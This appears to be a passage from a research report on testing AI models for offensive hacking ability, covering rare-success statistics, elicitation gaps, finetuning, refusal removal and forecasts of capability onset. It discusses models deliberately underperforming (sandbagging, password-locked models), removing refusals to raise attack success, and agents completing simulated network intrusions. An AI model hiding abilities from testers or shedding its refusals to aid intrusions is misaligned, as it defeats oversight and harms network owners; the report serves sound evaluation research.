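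Splitting doesn't have this problem with weights. For an agent, the tester could save the state of the whole simulated network, copy the most promising runs and let each copy continue with different random choices. But this requires a score to identify promising runs, and milestones provide only a coarse one. If a model passes nine out of ten milestones and almost never the tenth, there may be no way to tell a near miss at the last step from a hopeless attempt. Yang and colleagues point out that the ideal score would be the probability of eventual success given the run so far. At the start of a run, this is the success rate the tester wants to estimate, and learning the score from data would require successes.

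Yang and colleagues suggest a possible way around this problem, which is to train on a substitute signal. The signal would be a necessary condition for the event, such as issuing a certain kind of command, even if most runs that meet it still fail. Those extra failures only mean that the tester needs more samples. A signal that misses some ways of succeeding is worse, because training on it can steer the copy away from them. For an intrusion, the tester would need to know something that every successful route has in common, including any unplanned shortcuts.

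One advantage of hacking tests is that success is easy to check. Deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement, and the studies of harmful answers used another model as the judge. If such a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, an estimated rate of one harmful answer in 10,000 is very unreliable.

Retraining a copy might also give it an ability that the original lacks. In principle the weights correct for this, because a success by a technique that the original would use only once in 10²⁰ runs adds almost nothing to the estimate. In practice, the copy may keep succeeding by its new technique and never take the routes that the original would have taken, so the estimate comes out close to zero even when the true rate is one in 1,000. The copy's uncorrected success rate is also worth reporting, since an attacker who can retrain the model would succeed at that rate rather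 than the original's.

These methods seem most promising for one short, hard step of a longer task, starting from a prepared state. A short step needs few tokens, and success on a single step is easier to describe in advance. A developer could first try them on a step where the success rate is already known to be about 1%. At $3.81 a run, the price for one of Irregular's challenges, 3,000 ordinary runs would cost about $11,400 and yield about 30 successes. An estimate from a few hundred runs of an altered model should be within a factor of two or so of the rate in those ordinary runs. If it isn't, there is little reason to trust the same method's estimate of one in a million on a harder step.

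## How much of a zero is due to weak testing effort?

All the bounds and estimates so far take the test set-up as given. If a model fails all 1,000 runs, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 0.3%, but only with the tools, prompts and token budget that the tester used. The confidence interval accounts for chance but not for the elicitation gap, which is how much better the model could do with a better set-up. More runs with the same set-up don't reduce that gap.

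To see how the gap enters the statistics, suppose that a capable attacker's set-up would multiply the success rate by a factor G. After n failed runs, the upper bound on the attacker's success rate is about

$$\frac{3G}{n}.$$

If G is 10, a thousand failures rule out only attacker success rates above 3%, and ruling out a danger level of 1% takes about 3,000 failures instead of 300. Some set-ups make success impossible, for example because the token budget runs out before any model could finish. G is then infinite, and no number of failures can rule out any attacker success rate.

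Nobody knows G for a model that has never succeeded. Testers can measure it on tasks that models already solve, but success rates on those tasks have little room to rise. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) examined how much an attacker could improve an agent built on an open model with eight hours of computing on one H100 chip, at a cost of less than $36. On 36 hacking exercises from a competition for high-school students, the basic agent succeeded in 58% of single runs. The best use of the budget raised success to over 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%, though part of that gain came from allowing several attempts instead of one. Because the agent started at 58%, no method could have achieved a relative gain of more than 72%.

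The same relative gain has a much larger effect on a long task that the model almost never finishes. If a task has ten independent steps and better tools raise the success rate on each step by 40%, from 0.5 to 0.7, the end-to-end success rate rises from 0.1% to 2.8%, so G is 29.

| | Chance of a success in 100 runs | Chance of a success in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original tools (0.1% per run) | 9% | 62% |
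| Better tools (2.8% per run) | 94% | Almost 100% |

A tester who makes 100 runs with the better tools is much more likely to see a success than one who makes 1,000 runs with the old tools. The tester with the old tools is also likely to be misled. If the danger level is a 1% success rate, 1,000 runs with the old tools would rule it out with 95% confidence more than 99% of the time. That conclusion would be correct for the old tools, but an attacker with the better tools would succeed at almost three times the danger level.

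### Token budget

Some elicitation methods only multiply a success rate that is already above zero, but others can turn an exact zero into a success. Of the latter, a larger token budget has the best evidence.

In May 2026, AISI explained that it caps models at 2.5 million tokens per task on its older hacking suite to keep results comparable. Without the cap, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate how long a task they can handle. But the cap, together with a simple scaffold, lowers the scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within the cap, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

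AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, the 32-step cyber range. The later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. AISI thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that budget, especially for recent models. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the range with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a cap of 2.5 million, both models would presumably have scored zero, no matter how many runs AISI did.

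AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, also reports that raising the budget from 10 to 50 million tokens let models solve an additional 8% or so of the tasks tested. The average run at the higher limit cost about $10. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and newer models gained more than older ones.

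Extra tokens raise scores much less on some other kinds of work. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget on a set of medical questions from 16,000 tokens to 10 million, the average score rose by 0.3 points. Nearly doubling an already large budget on a software engineering benchmark also added 0.3 points. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit, as it usually can in hacking.

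A fixed token budget can also make a capability seem to appear later than it did. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. A cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. If a model needs 30 million tokens to complete an intrusion but the test allows 2.5 million, it scores zero, and so do its successors until one is efficient enough to finish within the cap. If the number of tokens needed halved every six months, the test would date the capability about 21 months late.

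Testing with too few tokens can make progress look slower as well as delay detection. For models released over the past year, AISI measured about 60% faster progress on hacking tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. It now tests at several budgets, which seems right. Testers can compare model generations at a fixed token cap and base the alarm on results from the largest budget they can afford.

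### Tools and scaffolding

A missing tool can also produce an exact zero. A model that can't run commands won't break into a network, however much it knows about networks. In its guidelines on elicitation, METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, set a minimum for what a model should have: room to reason step by step, a command line with visible output, and some way to manage tasks too long for its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). The guidelines also list faults unrelated to the model's ability, such as a scaffold that accidentally cuts off the task instructions.

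Once the essentials are in place, the evidence that better scaffolds help is mixed. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on 139 questions that require tools such as web search and file reading. One was a simple loop of acting and observing, another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third wrote a plan before carrying it out. Five models attempted each question three times. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 percentage points excluding runs affected by a software defect, or by 14 points counting those runs as failures. For GPT-5.5, the difference was 6 points.

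Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but on the harder questions the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from the structured scaffolds. Some of this gain may be due to tools, since the simple loop had different tools from the other two scaffolds.

METR (2026) found no such advantage for elaborate scaffolds when it ran two models in their developers' commercial coding agents and in its own general-purpose scaffolds. When METR resampled the results to allow for chance, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in a simple loop in 50.7% of the resamples. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget to 32 million barely changed its result. METR points out that people mostly use these products interactively. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although no user was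 present.

These results are compatible if most of the gain comes from moving from a poor scaffold to a competent one. But it is hard to know which scaffold is competent for a given model. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in the simple loop and GPT-5 in a more complicated scaffold, so a tester who tried only one scaffold would have underestimated one of the models. Both studies also measured performance across many tasks, which can't show whether a better scaffold makes a previously impossible task possible.

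*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering that question. In an earlier study by the same organisation, RAND, people with access to chatbots from August 2025 had eight hours to work on a set of hacking challenges and almost never solved the harder ones. When Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code in 2026, it solved each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge. Success on the harder challenges therefore rose from nearly zero to 100%, but the models had improved in the meantime and an agent had replaced a person using a chatbot, so nobody can tell how much of the rise the tooling caused.

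Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that a different model had made on a target. Testers who don't reset the environment between runs can therefore record a success that the model would not have achieved starting fresh.

### Prompts and repeated attempts

Repeated attempts can't raise a success rate of exactly zero, but k attempts can multiply a tiny positive rate by up to k if the attacker can recognise a success. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit further answers to difficult academic questions, scores rose by 25 percentage points if the models learned whether each answer was right, and by 9 points if they did not.

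They also compared spending a fixed token budget on one long run with splitting it equally among ten short runs. On two sets of questions that needed no tools, the ten short runs raised the success rate by 19 and 28 percentage points. On three benchmarks where the model works in a persistent environment, as it would in a network, the gain was only 3 to 6 points. Some of the newest models did worse with ten short runs. On a task like The Last Ones, splitting 100 million tokens into ten runs would give each run 10 million, well below the 30 million that any success required.

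Rewriting the prompt after each failure is more promising than plain repetition. Wei and colleagues had the model read the record of its last failed run and add to the task description before trying again. The model solved more exercises this way than with the same number of plain repeats, though each retry required one extra model call. The method might also help with a task the model has never solved, since it can avoid the mistakes of its last attempt. But the evidence comes from exercises on which the agent already did fairly well.

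Tests that measure pass@k from identical runs miss the gain from prompt refinement. But Wei and colleagues point out that prompt refinement, like plain repetition, works mainly on targets that an attacker can reset or copy, such as a program on the attacker's own computer. If a target allows only one attempt, the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand, which takes more compute.

Hints are harder to classify. METR's guidelines treat missing general information, such as the date or how the tools work, as a fault that testers should always fix. But a model that fails because it lacks a fact needed for one particular task has a real limitation. Giving it that fact as a hint can raise its success rate from zero to nearly one by giving away the hard step.

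### Finetuning

Finetuning means training a finished model further on selected examples. To find out when finetuning reveals a hidden ability, researchers need a model whose ability they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the ability without the password.

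On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Demonstrations by a weaker model recovered only part of the ability, however many there were. This is a problem for tests of abilities beyond the best human experts, because nobody can supply good demonstrations.

A tester who has no demonstrations can use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and trains on the successful ones. Greenblatt and colleagues found that this often worked when the locked model already succeeded sometimes, but failed when the model started from random output, because there were no successes to reinforce. In one of their procedures, the model made 640 attempts each round and was trained on the best 64. At a success rate of 10%, about 64 of those attempts would succeed, while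 at 0.1% there is a 53% chance that none would.

Self-training in hacking also requires some initial successes. Wei and colleagues collected 33 successful runs on practice exercises and trained the model on them, which raised its success on exercises it had not seen. Training for twice as long made its attempts less varied, and it then did worse when it had many attempts at each exercise. If every practice run had failed, there would have been no data to train on. A tester whose model has failed every task would have to train it on easier tasks, or on single steps from prepared states, and hope that the improvement carries over. Greenblatt and colleagues found some evidence that it can, since demonstrations from one subject often unlocked a model's abilities in others.

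These models were small, predated the current generation of agents, and had an artificial lock. Newer studies support the main finding in other ways. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that adjusting only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the gain from full finetuning, and that adjusting a few thousand to tens of thousands recovered 95%. *Bits That Count* (2026) measures how much generalisable information a model absorbs during training, and finds that drawing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level.

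So a score that stays at zero after light finetuning on good examples is better evidence that the model lacks the capability than another hundred failed runs without finetuning. This evidence is weaker for a network intrusion than for the arithmetic and reading tasks in these studies, where a single example can show the whole skill. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that a model that deliberately underperforms may be harder to unlock than a password-locked one.

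### Refusals

If a model refuses a share r of its runs, removing the refusals multiplies its success rate by 1/(1 − r), as long as it would do equally well in the runs it refused. A model that refuses 95% of the time and succeeds in 20% of the remaining runs has an overall success rate of 1%. Without refusals, the rate would be 20%. If the model refuses every time, its success rate is exactly zero, and removing the refusals can raise it.

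METR lists refusals among the failures that testers must fix, because small amounts of finetuning would probably remove them. This is a judgement from experience, and METR described its guidelines as informed guesses with no experiment behind them. But refusals are easy to see, so a tester can count them by reading the failed runs, which is impossible for a skill that the model has but never showed.

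### Help from people

Human help can raise a success rate from zero more than anything else, but its results are the hardest to interpret. On the bottleneck task, for example, a person who does the one hard step raises the end-to-end success rate from 0.9% to 91%, the same increase as if the model had mastered that step itself.

One objection to this is that a test with a lot of help measures the helper's ability rather than the model's. Greenblatt and colleagues use translation as an example. A model that translates well when prompted to act as a professional translator already had the ability, but if the prompt includes a French–English dictionary, the ability may have come from the dictionary. Wei and colleagues barred outside help from their experiments partly because such help makes it harder to tell how much of the risk comes from the model.

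The objection is right that an assisted success doesn't prove the model could succeed alone, but assisted runs are still useful. Real attackers include experts, and the danger may lie in what an expert can do with the model. The fair comparison is between the expert with the model and the expert alone. If an expert needs a month for an intrusion but finishes in a day with the model's help, the model has contributed a great deal, even though it would have failed unaided. If the expert takes a day either way, the success is due to the expert.

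However, assisted successes don't count toward the end-to-end success rate as this report defines it. Testers should log each intervention and report assisted runs separately. Restarting a frozen program, as Sperisen and colleagues did, gives the model almost no knowledge and hardly affects the result, but telling it which server to attack may give it most of the solution.

### How much effort is enough?

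One position is that testers should match the strongest plausible attacker. Someone with the model's weights can finetune it, build new tools and spend far more than a tester, so a bound that holds only for weaker attackers offers no protection against them. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers at least keep increasing the number of attempts and the length of runs until the success rate stops rising, and show that it has stopped.

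Under this standard, testers have no obvious point at which to stop. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models were still improving on the short hacking exercises at 50 million tokens, so even a generous test may not reach the plateau. A score of zero creates the opposite problem, because it looks like a plateau from the start. A tester who tried The Last Ones with 1, 5 and 25 million tokens would have seen zero completions each time and might have stopped just before the first success became possible. When no run succeeds, testers have to look for a plateau in the number of milestones reached instead.

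The other position is that tests should account for the improvements that are realistic before the next test. METR's guidelines are meant to measure what a model could do with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", without requiring testers to do all of that work themselves. Testers do basic elicitation, fix every failure that is easy to fix, make an honest attempt at the rest, and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. In a companion report, METR (2024) suggests adding a safety margin for later gains made by the developer before the next tests or by outsiders who have stolen the weights.

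In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, METR judged the risk from further development by extrapolating its measurements six months ahead, and relied partly on OpenAI's own statements about elicitation. Limiting the period makes the work finite, but the conclusion depends on the next test happening on time and on the developer being able to act on the result.

The appropriate standard depends mostly on whether the developer can withdraw the model. A developer that serves a model over the internet can watch how people use it, test it again when a better scaffold appears, and restrict access. If the weights are secure, realistic effort before the next test is a reasonable standard for that developer. Once a developer publishes the weights, a later test can't undo the release, so the relevant period is as long as anyone might use the model. *Restricting the Model, Missing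 the System* argues on similar grounds that developers should do elicitation testing before release when they will have no control afterwards.

Under either standard, a tester with a row of zeros should first look for faults that could make success impossible, such as refusals, broken tools, missing instructions and token budgets too small for any run to finish. They are often easy to fix, and any of them can make a model well past the danger level score zero. After that, longer runs and light finetuning are better uses of money than repeating the same failed set-up a tenth time.

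The published result should describe the set-up in enough detail for others to improve on it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim stated without its elicitation conditions is really a claim about a testing configuration. METR also recommends checking the testers' declaration by having another team try to beat their score. If the second team gets three successes in ten runs where the first got none in a thousand, the difference is far too large to be chance and gives a direct estimate of how much the first team missed.

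## Can results from weaker models forecast the onset?

Repeated runs, milestones and better elicitation all measure a model that already exists. If a developer could forecast the onset from weaker models, it would have time to strengthen its safeguards before training a model with the capability. Whether this is possible depends partly on how gradually the capability develops. A sensitive enough test of weaker models can detect the trend if success rates rise gradually from tiny values, but if the capability is absent until some point in the series, even the most sensitive test will record only zeros before then.

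### Do abilities appear abruptly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. The paper lists dozens of examples. On simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, and then the score jumped at 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). It is also easy to misread why a model fails. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing at whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that its architecture was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat guessing at 540 billion parameters, without the architectural change they had proposed.

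*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the scoring creates most of the abruptness. If every token of an answer must be right, the success rates on single tokens multiply like those on the steps of a long task, so steady improvement on each token appears as a row of zero scores followed by a jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, the jump disappeared. With more test questions, even the smallest models beat chance under the original scoring. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 benchmarks, appeared under two all-or-nothing scores.

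Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six tasks, small models assigned increasing probability to the right answers while their scores stayed flat. But they doubted that a lack of partial credit fully explained the jumps in scores, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice questions, which have no intermediate steps to credit. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing, and showed that some of those jumps vanished under a continuous score.

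Later work found jumps that remain after the change of score. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, still saw jumps on two multiple-choice benchmarks when they measured the probability of the right answer. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model can't solve at all without a minimum number of layers. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of score explains some but not all of the reported jumps.

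*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) challenges both the view that capabilities appear suddenly at a certain size and the view that the jumps come from how success is scored. The study trained hundreds of small models that differed only in size and random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. The models trained on adding numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into a cluster of failures and a cluster of successes, even under a continuous score. As the models grew, the share of successful training runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped. Training only one model per size would probably have shown the jump and missed the gradual rise. Some runs succeeded with as few as three layers, or as few as two attention heads per layer, well below the size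 at which most runs succeeded.

The same split appeared in a real language model. Researchers reset the last layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B with 80 different seeds and trained each copy on news text mixed with some multiple-choice questions. One group of copies scored near zero, and the other scored at chance or better. All 80 copies of the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B were in the better group. The failing copies had not relearned the answer format, so this is evidence about a rather superficial skill.

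If dangerous abilities behave this way, a developer that trains each large model only once could miss the ability. Suppose 20% of training runs at some size would produce it. The developer would then have an 80% chance of getting a model without the ability, even though another run at the same size could produce it. A forecast would have to give the probability of the ability at each size, because no single size marks the onset.

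Researchers still disagree about which jumps in performance reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms. For an alarm, it matters more whether anything measurable changes before the success rate does. An intrusion either reaches its goal or fails, even if a test gives partial credit, and both sides accept that a score counting only full successes can rise suddenly.

### Sampling until something succeeds

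Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, tried to measure the small success rates that ordinary tests record as zero. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until one or two are right, up to a limit of about 100,000, and divides the number of successes by the number of samples. They then extrapolate to larger models. If every token of an answer has to be right, and the loss on each token (a measure of how badly the model predicts it) falls as the same power of model size N, the success rate should follow

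$$p(N)=\exp(-cN^{-\alpha}).$$

A plot of ln(−ln p) against ln N is then a straight line. If a model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and one twice its size succeeds once in 10,000, the line reaches a danger level of 1% at 8.6 times the size of the second model. But if the first model's true rate was two in 100,000, the line reaches 1% only at 20 times the second model's size. An estimate based on one or two successes can easily be wrong by a factor of two, so a forecast needs more successes or more models.

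Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and predicted the largest model's results from those of the smaller ones. For one series of models, they predicted a success rate of 5.987% on a set of programming problems, and the measured rate was 5.990%. On a task of naming films from emojis, which researchers had cited as an emergent ability, they predicted 0.31% and measured 0.26%. However, the largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the second largest, and about 2.6 times the training compute.

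The method did worse on eight tasks built around unusual patterns. On five of them, the success rate rose faster as the models grew, so a straight line fitted to the small models' results would have forecast onset too late. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 samples.

Hu and colleagues prove that the forecast can be too early or too late, depending on the task. If a task has several steps and each follows the law, progress on the whole task slows down because the hardest step limits it. The forecast onset is then too early, which is the safer mistake. If there are several ways to succeed and larger models switch to a better one, progress speeds up and the forecast is too late. A network intrusion has many steps and often several routes, so the forecast could be wrong in either direction. Sampling is also far more expensive for agents. At $50 a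 run, 100,000 runs of one task would cost $5 million.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed published data on how task scores change with loss and found a close fit to a simple trend only 39% of the time. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

### Finetuning weaker models to bring the onset forward

Snell and colleagues start from the observation that finetuning on a task lets weaker models succeed at it. The more examples they used, the weaker the model that began to beat chance. They measured a model's strength by its loss L on its original training text, which falls as models improve, and described performance as

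$$A\times\max(E-L,\,0)+B,$$

where B is the chance level, A is the speed of improvement and E is the loss at which scores start to rise. They estimated how E changes with the number of finetuning examples, and extrapolated back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. The result is a forecast of when models will succeed without finetuning.

They tested this on four benchmarks with OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They used saved versions of the 3-billion-parameter model to forecast when the larger models would start to succeed, and all four forecasts were close. They then left out the strongest saved versions to see how early a forecast could work. On a broad set of exam questions and a set of school mathematics problems, forecasts worked using models trained with about a quarter of the compute at which success began. The other two benchmarks required about half. They also forecast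 that LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve a difficult set of programming problems at about 325 billion parameters. They couldn't check this because the largest LLaMA 2 has 70 billion.

A model that scores zero can contribute to this forecast if it succeeds after finetuning. If finetuned models still fail every time, there is no rise to extrapolate from. Snell and colleagues warn that finetuning may help less with agents, which have to combine many skills. The method also looks for a visible rise above chance. LLaMA 2's score of 0.16% on the programming problems counted as no ability, but for a dangerous task, even a 1% success rate might be too high.

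### Predicting from general benchmarks

Another approach uses the fact that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) extrapolated a general measure of ability to a future date, then used an S-shaped curve to convert it to a score on the target benchmark. They tried two general measures, a combined benchmark score and a rating based on which of two models' answers people preferred. In tests on 38 past models, the typical errors were 8.2 and 9.5 percentage points respectively, compared with 12.5 when they extrapolated the benchmark score directly from release dates. In February 2025 they forecast that by January 2026 agents with a simple scaffold would solve 55% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and agents using the best public methods would solve 66%.

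An error of 9 points is tolerable for a forecast of 55% but too large for deciding whether a rate has reached 1%. The S-shaped curve does suggest how long a score can stay near zero while a model improves. On the standard (logistic) curve, going from 0.01% to 1% takes about as large a gain in general ability as going from 1% to 50%. A tester making 100 runs per model would probably see no successes for most of the rise from 0.01% to 1%. Scores of zero can't show how steep the curve is, so the tester has to estimate the slope from similar tasks and hope that it applies.

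*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a similar forecast of how much a new model would help people do harm, based on public benchmarks and earlier experiments with human participants. It cautions that the benchmarks that predict biological risk may differ from those that predict hacking skill.

### Time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes with a given reliability. To calculate it, testers run a model on tasks of many lengths and fit a logistic curve to the results:

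$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a-b\log_2 t,$$

where p is the success rate, t is the human working time, a reflects the model's ability and b is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. Unlike the score on a single hard task, the horizon can rise steadily while that task still shows only zeros.

AISI uses an 80% horizon for hacking. Under AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above both trends, and AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend or an isolated break.

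Such changes can move a forecast by years. Going from 16 minutes to 8 hours takes 4.9 doublings, or 39 months at the first rate and 23 months at the second. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, and by May 2026 Mythos Preview was completing every task in AISI's suite that takes a person 8 hours or more. AISI had never presented its curve as a forecast, and says the data do not show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

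AISI names several weaknesses in its estimates:

- Only six tasks take 8 hours or more, and few people have attempted them under timed conditions.
- Experts estimated the human time for nearly two-thirds of the tasks without anyone being timed.
- The trend rests on a small number of models, although leaving out any one of them changes the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Other estimates of the pace are similar. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, a hobby project from 2025, found a doubling time of about five months for hacking, based on one run per task and mostly on estimates of how long the tasks take humans. For software tasks, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives METR's doubling times as 196 days over 2019–2025 and 131 days since 2023. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) offers a possible reason for the steady growth.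 A tenfold cut in errors per step lets a model complete tasks about ten times as long, so the horizon grows exponentially if errors fall by a constant percentage each month.

However, doubling the horizon doesn't always require the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 software tasks and 26 models with a more flexible curve. They found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If hacking tasks also have a range of lengths over which difficulty barely rises, a model's horizon could move through that range quickly without the model becoming much more capable.

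A horizon at 50% or 80% reliability is also a late indicator if a 1% success rate is already dangerous. Suppose that success follows a logistic curve, with the odds halving each time the task length doubles. A model then has a 1% chance of success on tasks 99 times as long as its 50% horizon. If that 50% horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it will reach the length of a given attack 31 months after models first have a 1% chance of completing the attack. If the chance of an error that ends the attempt is instead constant for each minute of human work, the delay is 13 months. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, so we can't tell from its data which assumption is more accurate for an attack that takes days.

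### Warning signs during training

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) predicted when induction would appear within a single training run. Induction is the ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it earlier. Before a model can do this, it usually develops a component that attends to the previous token. Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random seed, and raised an alarm when that component reached a set strength. The alarm came a median of 975 training steps before the ability, or about 15% of the way through training. Howe used half of the models to set prediction intervals 300 steps wide, and the intervals contained the true time for all 15 other models. Howe then kept the rule fixed for 20 models trained in two new settings, and the intervals contained the true time for 19 of them.

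The rule gave no false alarms in the first 18 training runs that Howe designed not to produce the ability, for example by removing repetition from the training text. Howe then created an artificial language in which attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, and the rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs on this language where induction couldn't develop. A stricter rule, which also required early signs of the behaviour itself, gave no false alarms in 33 runs designed not to produce the ability, including those ten. By the same calculation as for failed runs, the stricter rule's false-alarm rate could still be as high as 8.7% across all 33 runs and 26% on the artificial language.

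This is the most carefully tested forecast of the group, but it was tested on a task least like a network intrusion. The models were tiny and learned an ability whose precursor was already known. Nobody knows the precursor of most dangerous abilities. A leading developer also can't train dozens of full-size models to calibrate an alarm, let alone ones deliberately kept from learning the ability.

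### Forecasting a date or a ranking

| Method | What it needs when scores are near zero | What it forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | A few successes from several weaker models | Success rate at a larger size |
| Finetuning | Successes after finetuning | Training loss at which success begins |
| General benchmarks | A known relation between the benchmarks and the task | Score on a date |
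| Time horizons | Successes on shorter tasks | Task length on a date |
| Signs during training | A known precursor and comparable training runs | Training step at which the ability appears |

Only general benchmarks and time horizons forecast a calendar date directly, and neither is precise at low success rates. A developer can convert the other forecasts into dates because it knows its own training plans, but an outsider usually can't. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for large training runs doubles every nine months. At that pace, the two- to fourfold compute lead from finetuning would amount to roughly 9 to 18 months. Better algorithms shorten this lead. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that they account for 46% of the growth in time horizons, and at that share the lead would be about 5 to 10 months.

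A method can rank models well but give little warning. In Howe's experiment, a rule based on training loss predicted the order in which the 30 models would acquire the ability as accurately as the precursor did, but typically only 50 steps in advance. Similarly, when no model has completed a task, general benchmark scores can suggest which model is likely to succeed first, and so which one to test most thoroughly, but not when it will succeed.

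Changes in training methods can make all these forecasts wrong. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have the same capabilities, but only if they were trained on the same data. When Snell and colleagues compared two OpenLLaMA series trained on different data, one began to succeed at a higher loss than the other. Teaching a finished model to reason can also raise its success rate without changing its original training loss, so a forecast based on that loss would miss the improvement. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on one scale, found that every model to advance the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. In Howe's experiment, halving the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, made the gap between alarm and ability 2.3 times as long.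 The alarm still came about 84% of the way to the ability, though, and a rule based on that proportion worked for all five models in a further test.

A developer that adopts a new training method can apply it to small models first and repeat the sampling or finetuning forecasts on them. This costs much less than training the large model. However, Lourie and colleagues found that very small models need careful tuning before they show a reliable trend, with as many as 256 combinations of settings at each size. A government that tests only finished models has to wait instead until enough models have been made with the new method to fit a new trend. After two such surprises, AISI still couldn't tell whether the pace had changed.

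## Did the tests warn of the 2026 jumps in hacking ability?

In 2026, AI models completed simulated network attacks that no earlier model had finished. Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in April. By November, two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a harder network that AISI had built in the meantime. Earlier scores gave some warning of the first success but didn't indicate when it would happen. The clearest warning of the second came from OpenAI's early tests of the new model itself rather than from tests of weaker models.

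### The Last Ones

The Last Ones has about 20 machines on four subnetworks, and AISI estimates that a human expert would take roughly 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. The attacker starts with a foothold inside the network, which nobody defends. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* lists 40 runs by six earlier models with the full budget of 100 million tokens, and none of these runs completed all 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 made ten runs each, and the other four models made five each.

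These six models failed every run, but five or ten failures each could not rule out a substantial success rate. The models did differ in the average number of steps they completed. Opus 4.6 had the highest average before Mythos Preview, at 16 steps. The technology news site The Decoder describes AISI's chart of steps against tokens used, on which older models such as GPT-4o flatten out early while the newest climb steeply past a million tokens. Anyone following the chart could see that models were getting further into the network. Mythos Preview then averaged 22 steps and finished three of its ten runs.

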